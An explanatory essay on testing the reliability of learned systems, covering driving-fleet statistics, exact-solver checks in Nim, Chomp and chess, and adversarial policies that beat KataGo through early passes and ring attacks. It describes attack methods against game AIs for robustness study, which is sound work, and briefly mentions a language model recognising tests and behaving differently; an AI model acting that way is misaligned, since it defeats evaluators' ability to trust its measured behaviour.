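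Suppose that one kind of game comes up once in a million test games, and that the system loses every game of that kind and no others. In 100,000 test games, there is about a 90% chance that this kind never comes up. The testers then see a perfect record and claim a failure rate of at most 0.003%. Their claim is correct, since the true rate in the test games is 0.0001%. But if an opponent later discovers the weakness and steers half of all games towards it, the system will lose half its games.

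Testing for longer is a poor defence. The testers would need about 3 million random games for a 95% chance of encountering this weakness, and more for a rarer one. A hostile opponent looks for the kinds of games that testers are least likely to have seen, as KataGo's developers learned when researchers trained programs to beat it. Differences between testing and use can also matter without an opponent, for instance if a language model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

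### Evidence from the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

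| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

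The distances in the lower rows are much longer because they allow for failures, which any real fleet will have. A small advantage over human drivers is also much harder to detect than a large one. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

Testing can continue after a system enters service, so a developer can start with a modest claim and strengthen it as the miles accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini agree that records from large numbers of copies in use have shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. Their example is the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. But testing in service exposes the public to the risk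 while the evidence is still weak.

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's published safety data. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% lower. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. Waymo did not train its cars from rules alone, so their record is not evidence for that method, but judging it involves the same statistical questions.

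To make the comparison fair, Waymo adjusted the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers at the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

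The total distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes of that kind. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are much more common.

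Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. Waymo points out that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about any of them, and it assesses each new version separately before release. The combined figures are good evidence about whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, describes later attempts to allow for changes in a car or its use. It adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

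Waymo's experience on freeways shows what can happen when the proportions change. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025 and paused it the following May after cars tried to drive through construction sites, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed freeway service in July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere.

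The repair had evidently not solved the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The three cars in one closure also illustrate that vehicles running the same software do not fail independently.

None of this necessarily contradicts the 82%. Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted as failures even if the comparison had included freeways. The same is true of most of the cases behind a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after some had driven past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. A record of few injuries supports a claim about injuries, but finding out whether the cars stop for school buses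 requires a separate count.

### Simulating rare events

Testers can also make rare situations common on purpose. In rare-event simulation, they run the system in a simulator that produces the dangerous situations far more often than the real world does, then correct for the exaggeration. Each failure counts with a weight:

weight = frequency in the real world / frequency in the simulator

In the example of the one-in-a-million game, the testers could start half of 1,000 simulated games in the dangerous kind of position. The system would lose all 500. Each loss has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002, and adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in a million. Ordinary testing would have needed millions of games to get near that answer.

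This works only because the testers already knew about the dangerous kind of game and how often it occurs. They would not have simulated it if they had not thought of it. If an opponent had begun steering half of all games into it, the correct weight would have been 1, and their estimate would have been too low by a factor of 500,000. Simulation can produce many failures, but testers need other evidence of how often such games occur in real play.

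The simulator also has to get the consequences of each action right. This is easy for chess, because the rules determine what each move does and only the opponent's behaviour is uncertain. A driving simulator needs an accurate model of what the sensors detect and how other people react. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

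These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash people have, but less informative about mistakes people seldom make, because the reconstructions started from human crashes. Kalra and Paddock include simulation and accelerated testing among the methods that should supplement driving on real roads, but warn that even with these methods it may not be possible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it. If a simulator contains no half-closed freeway lanes, the estimated rate of driving into one will be zero, however many simulated miles the car covers.

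## Comparing the system with exact answers

Testers can't tell from a record of wins and losses whether each move was right, because a player can blunder and still win. In games small or regular enough to solve, they can check every move with an exact solver, a program that computes the provably best move.

### Strong play and perfect play

A strong player beats good opponents, but a perfect player chooses a best move in every legal position, including positions that would never come up in a normal game. Silver and colleagues established AlphaZero's strength through matches, but matches can't establish perfection, since an opponent may fail to exploit the mistakes. Programs of this kind almost certainly do make mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) point out in *On the Road to Perfection?* that these programs get varying results when they play themselves, whereas two perfect players starting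 from the same position would always get the same result.

Zhou and Riis (2022) make a similar distinction in *Impartial Games*. They call a player a champion if it always gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any legal position. A champion may play badly in large parts of the game, as long as it can avoid them.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles. A player may take any number from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the complete solution since 1901. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 counters, and write these numbers in binary:

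| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns are added without carrying, so a column's sum is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The sum here is 010, which is 2. A player who faces a sum of 0 loses against perfect play, and a player who faces any other sum can win by making it 0. Every move changes exactly one pile and therefore changes the sum, so a player who faces a 0 has to leave a different sum. The opponent can then restore the 0 each time until the counters run out.

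The player to move must therefore change only the twos column. Reducing the 3 to 1 does this. The same change would turn the 4 into a 6 or the 5 into a 7, and players may not add counters, so there is no other winning move.

Removing a single counter from any pile changes the answer:

| Piles | Sum | Only winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Reduce the 3 to 1 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 3 | Reduce the 2 to 1 |
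| 3, 3, 5 | 5 | Take the whole 5 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 3 | Take the whole 3 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0 | None |

The position in the last row is lost, but one counter more or fewer in any pile would make it a win.

Networks learn most easily when similar positions have similar answers. In chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually guess reasonably well who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding one pile can remove all information about the winner. Self-play adds to the difficulty because the value estimate is trained on final results, and both sides blunder constantly early in training, so many of its targets are wrong. In separate experiments published in 2023, Zhou and Riis trained networks to tell whether a string of moderate length contains an odd or even number of ones, and found that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than guessing.

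For *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis trained one AlphaZero-style program on piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, a second with a pile of 11 added, and a third with piles of 11 and 13 added. After 500 rounds of training, the five-pile program's value estimate identified the winner in 90% of positions, and the six-pile program's did so in a little over 60%. The seven-pile program's estimate was right about half the time, no better than chance, and its policy was hardly better than random. Its Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off, so a tester who looked only at the rating would have seen progress.

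Even the five-pile program was closer to a champion than an expert. In the starting position, its policy gave a 97.9% probability to the winning move, taking the whole pile of 9. With two counters gone from the pile of 7, the only winning move is to take 7 from the pile of 9, but the policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8. Tree search did not correct this, as only about nine of its 4.2 million visits went to the winning move. That position is one legal move from the start, but the program would seldom have reached it in self-play because it nearly always opened by taking the pile of 9.

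Search did correct the program's mistake in a six-pile position, where the policy gave the wrong move a lower probability. It failed again in the seven-pile starting position, even with 4.2 million visits. Zhou and Riis list three winning moves there, but one of them, taking 7 from the pile of 9, appears to be an error, so the reference answers need checking too. By the rule above, the player should take 3 from that pile.

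To find out whether the network was the problem, the researchers replaced it in the five-pile game with lookup tables, which store each position separately and so do not have to generalise. The table of moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, though the table of values was about as good as the network's value estimate. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain piles. This removes the odd-and-even arithmetic, and the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds.

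Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if it has a fixed number of layers, a manageable number of units, and weights and thresholds from a fixed range. The proof uses a pile of two counters next to many piles that hold one counter or none. The only winning move is to take both counters from the pile of two if the number of single counters is even, and one of them if it is odd. A network that always found this move could tell odd from even for inputs of any length, and mathematicians had already shown that networks this limited can't. Ordinary networks are less restricted, so the proof does not apply to them.

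Riis also trained ordinary networks to imitate correct moves in Nim with 20 piles. A network that saw only the current position chose a right move about 8% of the time. A similar network that also saw the previous position reached nearly 100%. If the previous sum was 0, the second network only has to find the pile that changed and cancel the change. Marking its moves partway through training, when it got 54% of positions right, showed what it still had to learn. All but two of its 46,206 wrong moves were wrong only in the ones column. This was a single training run, and a network trained by self-play might never learn the trick. The trick also fails if neither player has yet brought the sum to 0.

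### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) applied exact solvers to two games that people find harder than Nim. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first to line up four discs wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular board, which removes that square and every square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

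The first player can always win at Chomp if the board has more than one square. If the first player takes only the bottom-right corner and the second player has a winning reply, the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same board. So some opening move must win, but the argument does not show which one, and on most boards a solver has to find it.

The two solvers grade moves by different standards. The Connect Four solver takes speed into account, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as wrong. In Chomp, a move from a winning position is right only if it leaves the opponent in a lost one, so every mistake turns a win into a loss against perfect play. Moves from lost positions in Chomp are not graded, because none of them is right.

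Kong and colleagues trained each version of the program three times, on 7,000 games of self-play for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. They then had each version play 60 full games against itself and tested it in positions produced by random moves.

| Game | Version | Moves matching the solver | Faultless games (of 60) | Random positions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain AlphaZero | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
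| Connect Four | Trained with solver answers | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain AlphaZero | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Shown three positions | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Trained with solver answers | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain AlphaZero | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Shown three positions | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Trained with solver answers | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |

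Plain AlphaZero made at least one mistake in every game. On the rectangular Chomp boards, its first move was wrong in all 120 games, and its play became reliable only when little of the board was left. In one Connect Four game that Kong and colleagues print in full, it opened well away from the centre and turned a won position into a lost one.

On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the plain program made every winning move in the printed games. The easy strategy on these boards is for the first player to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The printed games follow this pattern exactly. Adding a column breaks the symmetry, and the program no longer plays well. Showing the network its three latest positions, an idea inspired by Riis's work on Nim, did not help. A move in Chomp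 removes a whole region, so the latest change does not show which reply is right.

The version trained with solver answers has an extra term in its loss, which grows as the policy moves away from the solver's best moves. Self-play and search stay the same, but the program no longer learns from the rules alone. On 10×11 Chomp, all 793 of its moves were right. By the formula for a clean record, its failure rate after 60 games without a mistake is at most about 5% of such games. But it got 6 of the 35 random positions (17%) wrong.

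All 793 moves that the solver marked were the first player's. The solver could mark moves only in winning positions, and the second player never had one because the first player never lost its advantage. The 60 games therefore contained only positions that follow from perfect play by the first player, while random moves lead to many others. Anyone who judges a system by its usual games is judging it on positions that its own policy has selected.

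How much the gap matters depends on how people will use the system. If it always moves first on a full board, it only needs to handle positions that opponents can reach against its moves. Opponents may make replies that the system would never choose in their place, and its 60 games against itself cover few of the resulting positions. If it might take over a game halfway through, the random positions are the better guide. Thirty-five is a small sample, though a larger one was possible because a 10×11 board allows only 352,716 Chomp positions, few enough for a solver to mark them all.

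On the 9×10 board the results are reversed. The program got all 34 random positions right but made mistakes in 26 of the 60 games. These figures are compatible because 34 correct answers in a row only limit the error rate to about 8%, and the program got about 5% of its marked moves wrong in full games. With nearly 19 marked moves per game, that rate is enough to produce mistakes in many games.

The Connect Four solver also showed how misleading game results can be as training targets. Plain AlphaZero won from 14% of the positions that were lost for it, because its opponent, a copy of itself, blundered. In training, each of those games would have taught the network that a lost position was a win.

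### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but there are now endgame tables, like those Stockfish used, for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses such tables to check people's moves and finds that even the best players make errors in these simple-looking positions.

Haque and colleagues did the same for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and by 2020 had surpassed its published strength. They tested nine endgames with three or four pieces, using every distinct position in which a wrong move could change the result. Unlike the Connect Four solver, they ignored speed and counted a mistake only if the move turned a win into something less or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with one that had barely begun its training. Across the six four-piece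 endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions, the error rates were:

| Network | Without search | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With a short search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions. In the three-piece endgames it made 5 mistakes in 54,031 positions on its own, and none with search. Haque and colleagues tested all of those positions rather than a sample, with settings chosen to make the program repeatable, so the search result verifies that Leela, with those settings, never gives away a win or a draw in those endgames.

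A program could meet that specification by keeping a won position won on every move, yet fail to deliver checkmate before the fifty-move rule lets the opponent claim a draw. Haque and colleagues left the question of progress toward checkmate for later work.

Mistakes were more common in unusual positions. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. Without search, the strong network got 2% of those draws wrong, compared with 0.25% of all positions in that endgame. Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position, the network alone rated a winning pawn move highest, but the search initially selected a king move that only draws, and switched to the pawn move after about 2,700 visits.

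Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added a 1% sample of several five-piece endgames and used a different setting, meant to match Leela's strength to Stockfish's. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.3% of winning positions and 1.1% of drawn ones. The rates for Stockfish, which by then also used a neural network, were 1.5% and 1.7%. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's rate rose to about 3.5%. In the four cases where the researchers added a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

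### How much the mistakes matter

The Nim, Connect Four and Chomp programs were tiny compared with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games, about 3,000 times as many as the Connect Four program had, so these results don't show that AlphaZero gets a fifth of its moves wrong. Leela's two networks show how much a program can improve with longer training. Kong and colleagues describe their plain program as strong, but they report no matches against other players, so they have much better evidence that it is imperfect than that it is strong. Zhou and Riis state that they did not set out to prove that such programs can't master Nim.

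Networks may also be unusually bad at these games. Nim and Chomp depend on exact relationships across the whole board, and the quick success with separately owned piles suggests that other games are much easier. This explanation fits Connect Four less well, because players don't share pieces and a network can learn a lot from local patterns. Chess can pose similar problems. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, and Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, though a few visits of search corrected it. The buyer of a system often can't tell before testing whether its task contains a part like that. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

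Missing a perfect move may not change the result. Some of the Connect Four mistakes only delayed a win, and an opponent can't exploit a mistake without noticing it. Perfect play matters more when one bad decision can do serious harm or when an opponent can search for bad decisions in advance. In those cases, exploitability, which measures how much the best possible opponent could gain, is more useful than the percentage of perfect moves.

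### Where no exact answer exists

Checking a system against exact answers requires a solved game, and solving a game usually means working through its positions. That is feasible for 352,716 positions of Chomp but not for the 10⁴⁷ positions of chess. Some chess positions outside the endgame tables also have provable answers. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a puzzle with a forced checkmate. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the checkmate, and 92.5% of those positions were in lines that began with a tempting capture. Such puzzles can reveal a mistake, but they can't provide an error rate for ordinary games because people choose them for their difficulty.

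For many tasks outside games, more computing power would not help, because there is no agreed best action to compute. A driver approaching a half-closed freeway lane may have several reasonable options, and people may disagree about how to weigh delay against risk.

People who have a fast exact solver can usually just use it. They need a learned system mainly for problems nobody can solve exactly, so most of these comparisons are evidence about a training method rather than about the system somebody wants to use. Chess endgames are a partial exception, because the same Leela program plays the endgame and the rest of the game. Even there, we cannot infer the error rate with thirty-two pieces on the board from a low error rate with four.

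When exact answers aren't available, testers can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests that compare Leela's value estimates for pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, or the positions before and after a forced move. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, though the tester may not know which. Estimates that agree may still both be wrong.

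## Searching for failures with an opponent trained to find them

Consistency checks can expose a wrong value estimate, but they don't show whether an opponent could win because of it. A more direct test is to train a second program only to beat the first. The second program can succeed by finding one kind of situation that the first handles badly and a way to reach it, even if it isn't good at the game in general.

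### Exploitability

A successful opponent of this kind gives evidence about the exploitability of a fixed policy. As a formula:

exploitability = best possible opponent's average result − average result under perfect play

Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If both sides play perfectly, the average score is 0.

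| Opponent | Opponent's average result |
|---|---|
| Chooses evenly | 0 |
| Always plays rock | 0 |
| Always plays scissors | −0.25 |
| Always plays paper | +0.25 |

The program's exploitability is 0.25. Testers who tried only the first three opponents would never have seen it do worse than break even.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can compute the best possible opponent of a Go program. But that opponent must do at least as well against the program as any that somebody has trained.

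### Why researchers expected self-play to work

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. If the program has a weakness that the copy can find, the copy wins games by using it, and training then corrects it. The hope that self-play will remove weaknesses also has some mathematical support. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play from the 1950s, each player keeps choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player using an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

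Practical training keeps only the latest network, instead of an average of all past play, and adjusts it to do better against a current or recent version. In rock-paper-scissors, this can cycle from too much rock to too much paper to too much scissors. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran fictitious play and simple self-play for 5,000 steps and added up what the best opponents could gain against each of the two players. The total for fictitious play was 0.025. For simple self-play it was 1.999 out of a possible 2, which means both players had become almost completely predictable.

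In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games such as Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C too. If so, strong programs can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest, and an opponent has to be better at Go than KataGo to beat it.

Even without any circling, a serious misjudgement costs nothing in training if it concerns positions that both copies avoid.

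### KataGo and the early pass

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. David Wu had released KataGo in 2019, and training its latest network had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). With a few thousand visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human players.

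The researchers froze one version of KataGo and trained a new network to play against it. The new network started from random weights and trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They also modified the tree search to sample each of KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. In self-play, a program can use its own policy to predict the other side's moves, but those predictions would have been wrong here. The researchers call this gray-box access, meaning that they could run the frozen network on any position but did not use its weights.

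A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it can learn little from the results. The researchers therefore trained it first against older and weaker versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version once its win rate passed a threshold. They also kept a feature of KataGo's design in which the network predicts, among other things, who will own each point on the board, so that it could learn something useful even from a defeat.

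The first successful opponent took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search.

The opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, stones left on the board count as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones. KataGo passed with the scattered stones still in place, and the opponent then passed too, which ended the game with the opponent ahead.

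KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them. Its mistake can look like a technicality, but it turned winning positions into losses under the only definition of winning it had ever learned from.

The researchers fixed this weakness with a few lines of ordinary code that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that it can't lose. The opponent then lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly (it won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, with neither side searching). A hand-written rule worked because passing is a single action that code can block. The next weakness was a mistake in judging positions, so there was no single action to block.

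### Groups that form a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program. They again started from an early version. Once the opponent could beat the latest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the remaining points. KataGo could usually save the group, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and it loses the game when the ring is captured. In six sample games without search on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent won by 106.5 to 137.5 points on a board with 361 points.

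The opponent itself used only 600 visits per move. Its results were:

| KataGo's search | Version | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play averages 0, so the opponent's 95.7% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.91 out of a possible 1. The last two rows are based on few games, and the true win rate at ten million visits could reasonably be anywhere from 58% to 83%. Extra search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home equipment. The benefit is limited because the search uses the network's value estimate at the end of each line, so the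 network's mistake carries over unless the line reaches the capture.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning. They stayed above 99% for most of a typical game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. An operator who planned to step in when the estimate dropped would have been too late.

KataGo beats professionals and the opponent beats KataGo, but the opponent loses to most amateurs, including novices. So even at KataGo's level, players can't be ranked so that each one beats everyone below it. The losses to amateurs also rule out the explanation that the researchers had found a more efficient way to train a better Go program.

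People can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more leading programs.

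### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 by changing KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

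Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested a longer run of this defence and two other defences. They judged each one by training new opponents against the defended program, since a defence that stops only earlier attacks is of limited use.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
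| Added positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separate attempt | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separate attempt | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network type | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

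The researchers estimate that the versions of KataGo with added positions are already superhuman at 64 visits. The 27% figure comes from the project's own summary, *Beyond the Board*.

Wu kept adding example positions as players found new kinds of ring, until the examples made up a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games. The resulting networks never lost to the original opponent. Retraining that opponent with 8% of the compute used to train the defended program brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, with only a slight variation on its old strategy. The May 2024 figure at 65,536 visits is higher, but it comes from a different opponent, so it doesn't mean that the extra examples made KataGo worse.

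The gift attack, which took 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, relies on the "superko" rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position, and not on rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and would then need to take one back. Superko forbids the recapture, so a group of the opponent's that had been dead comes back to life. KataGo's developer reports in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's raw outputs in these positions. The network receives the rule as an input, but the rule matters so rarely that training had apparently not taught the network to use it here. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so KataGo can avoid it fairly easily with more search.

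In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest in self-play, then trained the opponent against the repaired KataGo. The final program beat all the earlier opponents nearly every time when it had at least 16 visits. The ninth opponent, which was trained for longer than the others, won 42% of its games against the final program when that program had 65,536 visits, and 90% when it had a lower search setting. In total, the opponent's training used 26% as much compute as the final program's.

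The researchers also trained a separate opponent that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defended program's compute and found another ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. These differences seem slight to a human, and none of the variants is much harder to defend against than the others, but KataGo had to learn nearly every one separately.

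**A different network type.** KataGo and most other Go programs use convolutional networks, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to evaluate a group piece by piece and so fail to detect that it closes into a ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues spent 563 GPU-days training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the board directly to any other. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An opponent retrained against it won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. Even the original opponent, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the new program used 512 visits.

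In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as repairing the program against them. Wang and colleagues had noticed that each repair also increased the compute the next attack needed to reach a given win rate. They think that enough repairs might eventually make a successful attack impractical, though nobody has yet carried the process that far.

### Is self-play to blame?

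Ring attacks have beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as well as KataGo. These programs come from different developers, so the cause is probably something they share. Convolutional networks have been ruled out, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, a program's opponent always has the same strength and style, which does little to encourage exploration. The program may learn a way of judging groups that works in all its training games but fails badly in other games.

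In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains how this could happen. A group is safe if it has two real eyes, and players use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule works for nearly every group, but it fails for a group that loops back on itself, because the loop can hold together stones that would otherwise be cut apart. One such shape, the two-headed dragon, lives with two eyes that both look false. These shapes are very rare in self-play, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups and evaluates them incorrectly.

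Rarity explains why the mistake appeared, but it doesn't fully explain why the mistake has been so hard to remove. KataGo has trained on many thousands of ring positions and still fails on new variants, whereas a person usually understands the idea after a few examples. Wu points to the huge number of combinations of ring size, kind of eye, empty points around each group, and whether several groups are racing to capture one another. Self-play covers such combinations reasonably well for ordinary groups, but what KataGo has learned from those groups does not carry over to rings. That looks like a failure of the network to generalise as much as a fault in self-play.

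The experiments can't separate these explanations. The vision transformer's defeat shows that the weakness isn't unique to convolutional networks, but it doesn't show that self-play is the cause, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues accept that the cause could be deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer might do better. A convincing test would need a strong Go program trained without self-play and an equally determined attack on it.

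### KataGo in 2026

In the interview that Go Magic published in 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the problem "still unsolved", because some combination with a large enough ring will still defeat the network.

By August 2026, KataGo had released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. This evidence concerns ordinary games, and the earlier transformer lost to ring attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to think the problem has been solved. Finding out how much has changed would require training new opponents against the new networks.

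KataGo can also lose without any trick. In a 2026 match that Lantz describes in *Go Lives*, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo started with a two-stone advantage, lost the first game and won the next two, apparently by playing normal Go. But Shin, one of the best players in the world, needed those two stones to win, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win by using a ring.

### How much the weakness matters

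Ring positions hardly ever arise in normal play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness. A rare wrong evaluation of a ring matters little to someone who uses the program to review their own games.

That is reassuring only if nobody is trying to create a ring, since a hostile player can make one appear in nearly every game. The same reasoning applies to any system whose users or rivals benefit when it fails. It applies much less to a system that faces only weather or worn machinery, which can be harsh but do not search for the worst case.

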